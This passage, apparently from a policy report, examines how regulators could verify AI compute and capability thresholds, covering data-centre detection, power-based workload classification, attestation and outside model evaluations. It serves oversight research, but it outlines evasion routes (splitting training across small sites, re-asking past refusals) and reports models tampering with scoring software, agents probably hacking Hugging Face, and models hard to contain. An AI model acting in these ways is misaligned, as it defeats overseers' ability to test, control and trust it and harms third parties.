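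Supply-chain tracking thus works best for chips not yet made. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this part of the problem solvable with today's technology, since governments could in the worst case halt production at a handful of factories. Their analysis leaves out legal and commercial obstacles and covers only specialised AI chips, not the graphics cards in home computers.

### Searching for buildings

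If the records leave a gap, investigators can look for the data centre itself. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the cooling equipment is the clearest sign of a data centre when seen from the air. Koopmanschap and Barten examined this sign at four sizes of facility, from largest to smallest, measured in H100-equivalents (the number of H100s with the same computing performance). They assume about 1 kW per chip. The table adds how much computation each site could perform in 90 days at 40% utilisation.

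| H100-equivalents | Power | FLOP in 90 days | What is visible from outside | Detection if nobody is hiding the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 × 10^26 | Cooling plant and power lines on an industrial scale | Reliable |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 × 10^25 | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building | Mostly reliable |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3 × 10^24 | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Much harder |
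| 100 | 0.1 MW | 3 × 10^23 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Infeasible from outside |

Deliberate disguise lowers confidence in every method described here, and Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because it has a row of cooling towers beside a small building. It fits into about 2,000 square metres, and in the United States only 3% of commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents does not need towers. A facility small enough to fit in a container uses a type of cooling unit found on 43% of all US commercial buildings, so its cooling does not stand out.

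The 10 MW line is less firm than the table suggests, because it comes from a single analysis. In 2025 Joshua Clymer built an automatic classifier to find data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample therefore contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, and the 4.6 MW cluster for a 90-day run at the EU's threshold falls in this untested range. Koopmanschap and Barten themselves caution that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than those in published research.

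Reaching California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP with a 90-day run takes a site more than three times the size of the smallest that satellites find reliably, if the developer puts all its chips in one place. The draft treaty also notes that the power lines feeding the largest sites are visible in publicly available images, as are those feeding aluminium smelters. Wasil and colleagues think infrared images may help to reveal the waste heat.

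Satellite images can also reveal a large data centre while it is being built, long before any training begins. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, adds that data centres need many specialised components besides chips. The suppliers' records, along with news reports and social media posts about construction, could help investigators choose which images to examine. The paper treats imagery as most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites, because a photograph of a building doesn't show how many chips are inside or what they are doing.

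### Electricity, insiders and money

Data centres draw power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use far less at night. An analyst with a utility's records could search for large, flat loads, but cryptocurrency mines have the same profile. The US government has identified 137 of these mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. Telephone exchanges, cold stores and factories that run around the clock can also look similar.

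The number of data centres to check grows quickly as the power threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate, made with 70% confidence, that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide drew more than 10 MW. Inspectors could visit all of these over a few years. The same source put the number above 0.1 MW at 10,000 to 30,000, and data centres that small are also hard to distinguish from millions of other commercial electricity customers. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s would need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, which they consider too little to reveal a secret site.

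Evidence from people depends less on the size of the site. An engineer, a contractor or a neighbour may know about a facility that no satellite image would reveal, and can also say what it is for. Wasil and colleagues propose that governments pay for such information, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does by giving whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. In one case, three people who reported the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular in-person interviews, because a state might prevent employees from contacting anyone, but these interviews would need the state's permission.

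Banks could report unusual purchases of AI hardware, much as they already report suspected money laundering. AI chips are expensive enough that even a small cluster is a large transaction. But bank reports and insiders are both less likely to reveal smaller clusters, since a smaller site employs fewer people and its purchases attract less notice. Nobody has published an estimate of how likely an insider is to come forward, so a regulator can't estimate a detection rate for insider reports as it roughly can for satellite images.

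### Training spread over many sites

All the estimates of detectable size assume that one training run occupies one site. Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, consider this assumption unsafe and would rather track chips than search for data centres. Their main reason is distributed training, in which several data centres train the same model and exchange updates over a network.

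A common way to split a training run across sites is to give each site a copy of the model and a different share of the data. The sites then combine their parameter updates to keep the copies synchronised. This takes a lot of communication, but researchers have found ways to exchange updates less often. Google trained its first Gemini models across several of its own data centres. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected runs over many smaller sites to become practical, although the evidence then came mostly from small academic experiments.

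Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run that needs 100,000 H100s. A monitor who expects a single site will look for one of the largest data centres in the world. If the developer splits the run across 20 sites of 5,000 chips each, every site draws about 6 MW, which makes it too small for satellites to find reliably. They suppose, for illustration, that this might cost 30% more, and conclude that a state determined to break an agreement could easily afford it.

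Based on the figures in the first table, ten sites of 3,250 H100s could together pass 10^26 FLOP in 90 days if the network did not slow them down. Each would look like the site of a 10^25 FLOP run. If the network made training take 30% longer, they would need 117 days. Exempting small data centres from inspection therefore creates a gap that grows as distributed training improves, though the developer still needs about as many chips in total, or more.

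Scher and Thiergart have two further reasons for preferring to track chips. When they wrote, more than 80% of data-centre electricity went to work other than AI, so inspecting every large data centre would mean entering many irrelevant ones, including some that run secret government networks. Chips, by contrast, come from a few factories. They still recommend also watching data-centre construction, and think it may be enough in domestic regulation, where companies are less likely to go to such lengths to hide what they build.

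This argument is persuasive for future chips, but it doesn't address chips already sold. If several hundred thousand chips have no known owner, someone still has to search for them, and the search gets harder if the chips can be useful in clusters of a few thousand. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise find that locating hidden chips is the first monitoring task to become infeasible as the threshold falls.

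### Telling training from other work

Once a regulator knows where a cluster is, it has to find out what the chips are doing. The same H100s can train a model, serve it to users (inference) or simulate the weather. Workload classification means inferring the type of work from physical signals or records of chip activity. It doesn't give the regulator access to the model or the data, which makes it easier for developers to accept.

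Training repeats a cycle of forward pass, backward pass and parameter update, which leaves a pattern in the chip's power draw. Inference involves only the forward pass. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the update is the easiest part of the cycle to recognise. Power draw dips briefly during the update because the chip is moving numbers in and out of memory rather than calculating.

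Researchers clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open-weight language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Every recording of training included at least one complete update to the model's weights. A classifier then sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work, and was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data. The language models had between 4 and 21 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest in use, and the probe measured only one chip.

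Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, detected training without a probe, using nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce once a second, including temperature, memory use and power draw. Their data came from 1,404 runs on nine models of chip, including machines with up to eight chips working together. The classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It also worked almost perfectly on types of chip it had not seen, as long as it had learned from a range of others.

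Both results look strong, but a regulator would apply the classifier to thousands of chips at a time. Rahman and Tajdari report that 3.06% of the non-training samples raised a false alarm. At that rate, about 300 of 10,000 chips doing other work would be misclassified as training in any given half minute. The regulator could reduce false alarms by making the classifier less sensitive or by waiting until it flags many chips at once, but nobody has measured how much real training either change would miss in a cluster of that size.

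In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead looked for departures from declared work, so the checker doesn't need to know in advance what forbidden work looks like. The operator declares what the chip will run, and the checker records the supply current while the chip runs it. The checker then looks for any later departure from these recordings. On one H200 running a small language model, the method caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had inserted into declared work, typically within three seconds.

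The method also raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for more than eight of those hours and served a model for less than half an hour. No false alarms occurred while it served the model, but that period was so short that the true rate during such work could be as high as six an hour. Even the overall rate of one per 8.8 hours, if it held for each of 10,000 chips, would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour.

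An alarm from this method shows only that the work differs from the declaration. Kimpson found that the monitor was in alarm almost constantly when the chip ran undeclared work unrelated to AI. He compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an inquiry but does not prove a violation. The method also depends on a complete set of recordings. When he left idle time out of the recordings and the alarm settings, the monitor flagged nearly all idle time as suspicious. When the recordings were all made within a few minutes on one day, it flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days as undeclared.

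Kimpson's data also allow an independent test of the 97% classifier. Gargiulo and Kulp published two versions, one of which they also trained on examples of disguised training. On Kimpson's recordings of a chip processing users' prompts, the basic version misclassified 2.4% of the windows as training, and the other version misclassified all of them. Kimpson's model was much smaller than those used to train the classifiers, and his equipment differed in some ways. Still, a regulator relying on the second version would have falsely accused an operator that was doing what it had declared.

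### From one chip to a data centre

Metering a datacentre's main power supply would be more practical for a regulator than putting a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies whether such a meter could detect a large training run. When thousands of chips train a model together, they calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls about once a second. A slow chip or a change in temperature can alter this rhythm, so the researchers adapted a method used in sonar and gravitational-wave research to track drifting signals.

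In tests where the operator made no attempt to hide training runs, the method detected at least 96% of them from five minutes of readings. It gave false alarms in 1% of the five-minute windows without a large run, which would mean about three a day at a compliant data centre. When the evidence was combined over 24 hours, the test gave only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large run. The method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second.

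All of these figures come from simulated power data. The model of training power draws on published measurements, but the authors devised the inference model and have not compared it with real traces. They also assumed that one run accounts for 90% of the power used for AI work at the site, so the results provide little evidence about a run that takes up a small part of a busy data centre. They did not test the method on a real facility, because operators keep their power measurements private. Measurements from a single chip are a poor substitute, because they largely lack the communication pauses that produce the pattern.

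False alarms could also be more frequent in practice than in the simulation, because the meter detects any regular rhythm, not only training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham list other sources of such rhythms: scientific programs that repeat the same calculation, requests that arrive at fixed intervals, and control systems that switch on and off. Inference can also have a rhythm if the operator processes a large batch of documents or dedicates some servers to reading prompts. On one chip, they found that the chip's own power management caused a regular fluctuation. They suggest keeping a list of known sources for each facility, but the regulator would need access to the site to compile one.

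The table sets the four studies side by side.

| Study | Signal | Largest hardware tested | Main result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current at one chip, 10 million readings a second | 1 chip | 97% accuracy on unseen models | Only one H200 |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine of the chip's own readings, once a second | 8 chips | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false alarms | Readings must be tamper-proof |
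| Kimpson | Current at one chip, compared with declared work | 1 chip | All 188 training episodes detected | Under half an hour of declared serving |
| Kimpson, Baker and Graham | Power of the whole site | None, simulated | At least 96% detected, 1% false alarms | No measured data from a facility |

The largest real machine in these studies had eight chips, while a 90-day run at the EU's threshold needs about 3,250. Larger clusters may be easier to classify, because chips that train together have to exchange data in characteristic ways. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of the training on their multi-chip machines. It is reasonable to expect similar results from larger clusters, but no one has yet tested this at a working data centre.

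### How much work a power meter can rule out

Classification tells a regulator what kind of work is under way. A compute trigger also needs the quantity. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculated how much undeclared computation could take place without making a site's electricity use look suspicious. The difficulty is that an operation has no fixed energy cost. It varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, none of which a meter outside the chip can see. The limit is roughly:

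hidden operations ≤ unexplained energy ÷ lowest energy cost of an operation

The unexplained energy is the gap between the most and the least that the declared work and the building's overheads could have used. The hidden work it could have powered is also limited by what the chips have time to do. Measurements on Nvidia A100 chips showed that a power reading alone might fail to exclude hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity, so it may not rule out any hidden work at all. The figure can exceed one because capacity is stated in the declared number format, and hidden work might use a faster one.

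The hidden share falls to 5.9% of capacity if the checker can also re-run the declared work and measure its energy use, and accepts the strictest of the conditions considered. Whether that is enough depends on the size of the cluster. If the fraction were the same for H100s, 10,000 of them could still perform about 4.5 × 10^24 hidden FLOP in 90 days, which is below the EU's threshold. With 100,000 chips, the hidden amount could be 4.5 × 10^25, more than four times the threshold.

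### Attestation and recomputation

A chip could also report its own location or activity through attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement with a secret key stored inside it. The signature shows the recipient that the statement came from that chip. To prove its location, the chip replies to messages from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 km away. Scher and Thiergart like this method because it requires no visit to the data centre and can be limited to revealing the chip's general area. However, if someone extracted the key, another device could reply in the chip's place.

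Rahman and Tajdari's classifier could be used to check an operator that controls its own machines if the records of activity were attested. They state that their results hold only if the operator can't alter the readings, which would require protected sensors, signed transmissions and a way to verify the monitoring software. Kimpson and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the tamper-resistant hardware and firmware needed for this did not yet exist. Until they do, a verifier has to trust the operator to report the chip's readings accurately.

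Recomputation checks declared work by repeating part of it. The operator keeps a log of what its chips did and saves copies of the model at various stages of training. The checker picks a stretch between two copies, re-runs it on other machines and compares the result with the later copy. Checking a sample is enough to expose large falsehoods. If a fraction f of the entries are false and the checker re-runs k entries at random, the chance of picking at least one false entry is 1 − (1 − f)^k. With 5% false entries, 60 re-runs would find one 95% of the time, assuming the comparison reliably tells true entries from false ones.

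Recomputation shows that the declared work took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. To check for other work, Scher and Thiergart would add up the verified chip-hours and compare them with the total available. In 90 days, 10,000 H100s have 21.6 million chip-hours available, and a run of 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation needs about 7 million. Once the checker has verified more than two-thirds of the total, too little remains for an undeclared run of that size. The share that must be verified rises with the size of the cluster, reaching almost 97% for 100,000 chips.

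The declared work must also make sense. The RAND paper gives the example of a large AI company that claims to have used $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations. A regulator might want to look into that claim even if every entry matched.

The main obstacle to recomputation is that the checker needs the developer's code, data and partly trained model, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart propose doing the re-runs in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak these secrets. They call this "a tall order" between rival states, and no such facility existed when they wrote. Recomputation could be easier for domestic regulators if the law protected the developer's information and the developer trusted the regulator's security.

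Scher and Thiergart think limiting the connections between chips may be a simpler safeguard for clusters that should only serve models. Inspectors might let chips communicate freely within groups of 128 but restrict the data that passes in and out of each group. The cluster could still send text to users, which takes up little capacity, but training across many groups would be difficult because it requires exchanging much larger updates. The limit would also make such clusters hard to use in distributed training, although researchers are steadily reducing how much data that requires. Inspectors would need physical access to install and monitor the connections but would not have to see the developer's code.

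## What can outsiders learn about capabilities without cooperation?

Heim and Koessler, like Pistillo and colleagues, favour compute triggers partly because they think outsiders need a developer's help to establish what a model can do. Whether they are right depends on how the developer makes the model available. Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model. A model sold through an interface stays on machines the developer controls, so customers can only send it requests and receive answers. Other models never leave the company, and outsiders learn about them only from what the company publishes, what employees leak, or what the models do to other people's systems.

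### Open-weight models

The US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) have tested open-weight models in detail. In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had yet tested. It ran the model on cloud chips and checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on the GPQA Diamond science questions. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that gave a particular result. Two of the benchmarks used non-public questions, so DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model on them.

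| Benchmark | In DeepSeek's own report? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract reasoning) | No | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (software engineering) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber attacks) | No | 32%, estimated from part of the tasks | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek's figures suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as US models released two months earlier, but CAISI's results put it about eight months behind. CAISI, an outside tester, thus corrected a developer's account of its own model without needing the developer's permission.

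To combine the benchmarks, CAISI used a method from exam marking called item response theory. It gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and fits both to the results so that:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On CAISI's scale, a model that scores 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on a given task would be about 14 times as high. A single score suits a general ranking better than a capability trigger. CAISI weights five fields equally, so a model that was exceptional at cyber attacks but ordinary at everything else would get a middling score.

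AISI published a narrower comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. It gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and had them attack simulated computer networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI concluded that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the best closed models in cyber by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models through most of 2025.

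That range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro. V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and already behind the frontier in cyber. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few such networks. It also made no special effort to elicit the models' full capabilities, so it expects that the open models can do slightly more than its results show.

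CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was eight months behind the frontier, and AISI estimated five. These figures are compatible because CAISI tested five fields and AISI tested only one. The EU's legal test also compares a model with the most advanced models, so the choice of tasks could decide whether a model near the threshold meets it.

### Why the usual order reverses

Outsiders can check an open-weight model's capabilities more easily than its training compute. CAISI's evaluation contains no figure for V4 Pro's training compute, and running the model would not have produced one. As with Llama 3.1, outsiders have only the developer's statement of the number of training tokens.

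Published weights also let a regulator or the developer repeat a disputed test on exactly the same model months later because, as AISI points out, a provider can't change or withdraw them. Refusals are a minor obstacle. V4 Pro sometimes declined AISI's tasks, mainly those on reverse engineering, but AISI got past this by asking a few more times. CAISI notes in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards. Testing the weights therefore comes fairly close to measuring what a determined attacker could get from them.

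The test usually comes too late to stop a dangerous model from spreading, because nobody can recall the copies once the weights are public. A finding at that stage could still trigger duties for the developer, for instance on its next model. Closed models may give some warning, because a capability that appears in one today could be freely available in about half a year if the gap between closed and open models stays the same. AISI cautions against relying on this for the newest capabilities. Two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large gains, and AISI's results do not predict when open models will match them.

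### Models behind an interface

A test through an interface measures the model together with everything the provider has put around it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows what such a test can achieve and where it falls short. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI reported their results on 23 July. Because of how the model was hosted, they ran only some of their tests, and their overall cyber score for K3 rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. They still found that K3 completed the 32-step network attack by itself in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

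The US models in the same comparison had stronger protection. The institutes tested them with system-level safeguards disabled, which only the developers could arrange. The public versions keep these safeguards on. Someone who ran the same tests through the public service would probably have recorded lower scores, and could not have told how much of the difference came from the safeguards rather than the model.

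Testing a model through a commercial service can underestimate its capabilities. The model may refuse because the developer trained it to, or a separate filter may block the request or the answer. In either case the tester records a failure, although the model might have done the task easily. The terms of use may also forbid the requests needed to test for dangerous capabilities. Providers can watch for these requests and ban the users who send them, which AISI lists as an advantage of keeping weights closed.

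External tests can also be hard to repeat. A provider can update the model, adjust the filters or withdraw the product, and the tester may not learn which of these happened. If a regulator relied on a result from July and the developer disputed it in December, the model that produced it might no longer be available to either side. Dated records of every request and answer would help, but they can't replace repeating the test.

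Results from public testing are best read as a minimum estimate of a model's capabilities. If a model helps with an attack through the ordinary service, with its filters on, it can do at least that much, and its customers can get the same help. For a law concerned with what the public can obtain, such a result is more direct evidence than a laboratory test with the safeguards off.

### Showing presence and showing absence

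One success proves that a model can do something under the test conditions, but a model may still be capable of it after any number of failures. Kimi K3 completed an attack in one of ten attempts, which suggests a success rate of 10%. If that was its true rate, an equally capable model would have a 35% chance (0.9^10) of failing all ten attempts. The institutes would have needed 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

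After n attempts without a success, the highest success rate still compatible with the results, at 95% confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The most serious outcome in the exploit benchmark is running code of the attacker's choice on the target. K3 did not achieve this on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading US models achieved it on 20 on average. If we treat the tasks as interchangeable, the formula gives 7% for K3. An attacker with a 7% success rate who could try a hundred times would almost certainly succeed.

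The formula accounts only for chance. The model might also do better with other prompts, more computation or better tools, and it might be sandbagging. An outsider can narrow down these possibilities but cannot eliminate them.

A successful test also demonstrates a capability only under the conditions tested. The simulated network has no active defenders and imposes no penalty for setting off alarms. The institutes therefore concluded only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks when someone directs it to and gives it initial access. A legal finding would have to be limited to those conditions, or the developer could fairly object that nobody had tested the model against a well-defended company.

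Outsiders can sometimes tell from a site's small power supply that a training run stayed below a compute threshold, but no similar physical limit lets them rule out a capability. If a provider argues to the European Commission that its model poses no systemic risk because it can't do something, outsiders could refute the claimed inability with one good demonstration, but they could not confirm it.

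### Models that stay inside the company

Outsiders can't run an internal model, so they have to judge it by what it produces. Mathematics is the most favourable case, because an expert or a computer can check a proof without knowing where it came from.

In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had solved more than 100 open problems, but it did not say which. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). People have to check the rest. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga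 a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error and reports that OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found that only one had a Lean proof.

A valid Lean proof shows that a theorem is true, but not how much of the work the model did. An advisory group of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and compute behind such results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI estimated the compute but did not disclose the prompts or the model's name, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. It is hard to believe that people secretly wrote hundreds of new proofs, so the release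 is good evidence that OpenAI has a very capable model, but much weaker evidence of how reliable that model is.

Outsiders would need to see a model's failures to judge its reliability. OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The 372 families of results equal about 9% of that number, but this is not a success rate because a family can contain several results and OpenAI published only those it considered significant. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has called on the company to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, had noticed the same omission in August, when OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of its model Astra.

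First Proof, a challenge from February 2026, avoids part of this problem. Eleven mathematicians set ten unpublished problems from their own research and allowed a week for solutions. Because outsiders chose the questions, everyone knew how many there were, and the answers could not have been in the training data. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how OpenAI tried all ten with an internal model. OpenAI first claimed six solutions and later at least five, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*. But OpenAI ran the model itself, and a company with something to hide could decline to take part.

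The clearest case so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Outsiders could hardly have verified the mathematics more thoroughly. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separately written programs had checked the proof.

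Outsiders have no comparable check on what the AI contributed. Alpöge used an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He credits Claude with the crucial steps and writes that near the end it "far outpaced me", as quoted in the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. This is an Anthropic employee's account of an Anthropic product, and it appeared in the week the company floated on the stock market, though it may well be accurate.

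Mathematical results also provide little evidence about most of the capabilities that concern legislators. AISI warns that its cyber results do not support conclusions about other capabilities, and results in number theory are even weaker evidence about biological weapons capabilities.

### Whether leaks and incidents can support a legal finding

To find that a model meets a capability trigger, a regulator has to identify the model, show that the model did the work, and match that work to the capability named in the law. A repeatable test of published weights can meet all three conditions. Leaks usually don't identify the model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones,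 and that these were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. The sources are anonymous, and the article contains no test results. It gives a regulator good reason to ask questions, because it suggests that there are models nobody outside has examined, but it would not show that any particular model meets a legal definition. An employee who handed over internal evaluation results would provide much stronger evidence.

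An incident shows what a model has done outside the laboratory, but the victim may not know that a model was responsible. Mills attributes the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to unreleased models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026. The link to OpenAI's models came from OpenAI, which found four days after the disclosure that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its August technical report.

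A regulator could also rely on a developer's own statement that its model has a capability. A developer that has publicly claimed an ability would find it hard to deny later, although relying on the claim would not be external verification. The October manuscripts could serve as such a statement if a law named mathematical research as a capability. But developers have a commercial reason to advertise proofs and much less reason to advertise that a model can help with weapons.

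## What access does a reliable capability finding require?

Testing a closed model through its public service gives only a minimum estimate of what it can do, but a cooperating developer can remove many of the obstacles to a better estimate. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what a developer can offer into access to the model, information about the model, and time. It sorts access to the model into three levels. Black-box access lets an evaluator send requests and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds fine-tuning and a limited view of the numbers inside the model. White-box access gives full access to those numbers, which a developer can provide without letting the weights leave its servers.

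Black-box access can be defined to include much more than a customer gets, such as versions of the model without safety training, the model's unedited reasoning and the option to switch off filters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, logs and internal documents. According to the paper, developers still decide how much of this outsiders receive, and often allow only black-box access.

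### Which error each kind of access prevents

An evaluator can miss a capability the model has, or credit the model with one it lacks. Most kinds of access reduce the risk of missing a capability.

| What the evaluator gets | Error it helps to prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Many queries | Mistaking bad luck for inability | Whether a better prompt would succeed |
| Weeks of testing time | Underrating the model with a poorly adapted test | Abilities that nobody thought to test |
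| A version without safeguards | Counting refusals as inability | What the public can get from the released product |
| Reasoning traces | Misreading why the model failed or succeeded | Whether the written reasoning is complete |
| Permission to fine-tune | Missing abilities that prompts do not bring out | Whether the fine-tuning taught the ability |
| Checkpoints (copies saved during training) | Missing an ability that later training concealed | What the final version can do |
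| Proof of the model's identity | Testing one model while the developer uses another | Whether the test was any good |

The statistical precision of a capability score depends on the number of queries. If a model answers about half of 500 questions correctly, the 95% margin of sampling error is about 4.4 percentage points either way, and halving that margin takes 2,000 questions. Rate limits can prevent an ordinary customer from running that many queries.

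Grey-box access can reduce the number of queries an evaluator needs by showing the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token. Suppose a model would give a dangerous correct answer once in a thousand attempts. An evaluator who can only sample answers needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. With access to the token probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the probability of a given wording of the answer in a single pass. This works for short answers, but less well for long tasks that the model could complete in many ways.

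Evaluators need enough time because good tests take work. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. External evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can run existing benchmarks and basic red-teaming, but usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. A longer period adds delay, and the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, so the version evaluators receive at the start can differ from the one it releases.

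Removing safeguards means using a "helpful-only" model, which lacks the training that produces refusals, and switching off the filters. An evaluator who gets only one of these may still mistake a refusal for an inability to do the task. Reasoning traces help to tell the two apart. So does the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, because it may forbid certain answers.

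Fine-tuning gives a more reliable upper estimate of a model's capabilities than prompting does. This especially matters when users can fine-tune the model themselves, as they can with open weights. If an earlier checkpoint passes a test that the final model fails, the evaluator has reason to ask whether later training removed the ability or only suppressed it.

Developers have provided some of this access before. Charnock and colleagues report that developers have at various times let outsiders fine-tune closed models and read token probabilities, and that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK and US government institutes several versions of their filters to test. They know of no external evaluator that has had white-box access to a closed model, although such access has proved the most useful kind for finding hidden behaviour in open models.

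Deeper access also creates risks for the developer. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its architecture, and a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a real attack. Charnock and colleagues think developers could manage these risks with restricted accounts, audit trails and confidentiality agreements, as other industries do. They also think grey-box access is already feasible. The Code requires only "appropriate" access, so their view of what it requires at each level is an interpretation.

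### How much the test conditions matter

Even with good access, evaluators can get very different results from the same model. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the puzzle to the model and carries out its moves. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison between models. The higher score may be more relevant to a capability trigger, because it shows what the model can do with tools its developer already has.

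The scoring rule can matter even more. METR, a research organisation, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Its 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR had said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks, so only the lowest estimate falls within the reliable range.

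There is no neutral way to score a model that tampers with the scoring software. It has failed the assigned task, but it may have shown a hacking ability that a legislator would want to know about. An evaluator could discover the cheating only by reading records of what the model did, so a developer that handed over only final scores would hide the cheating.

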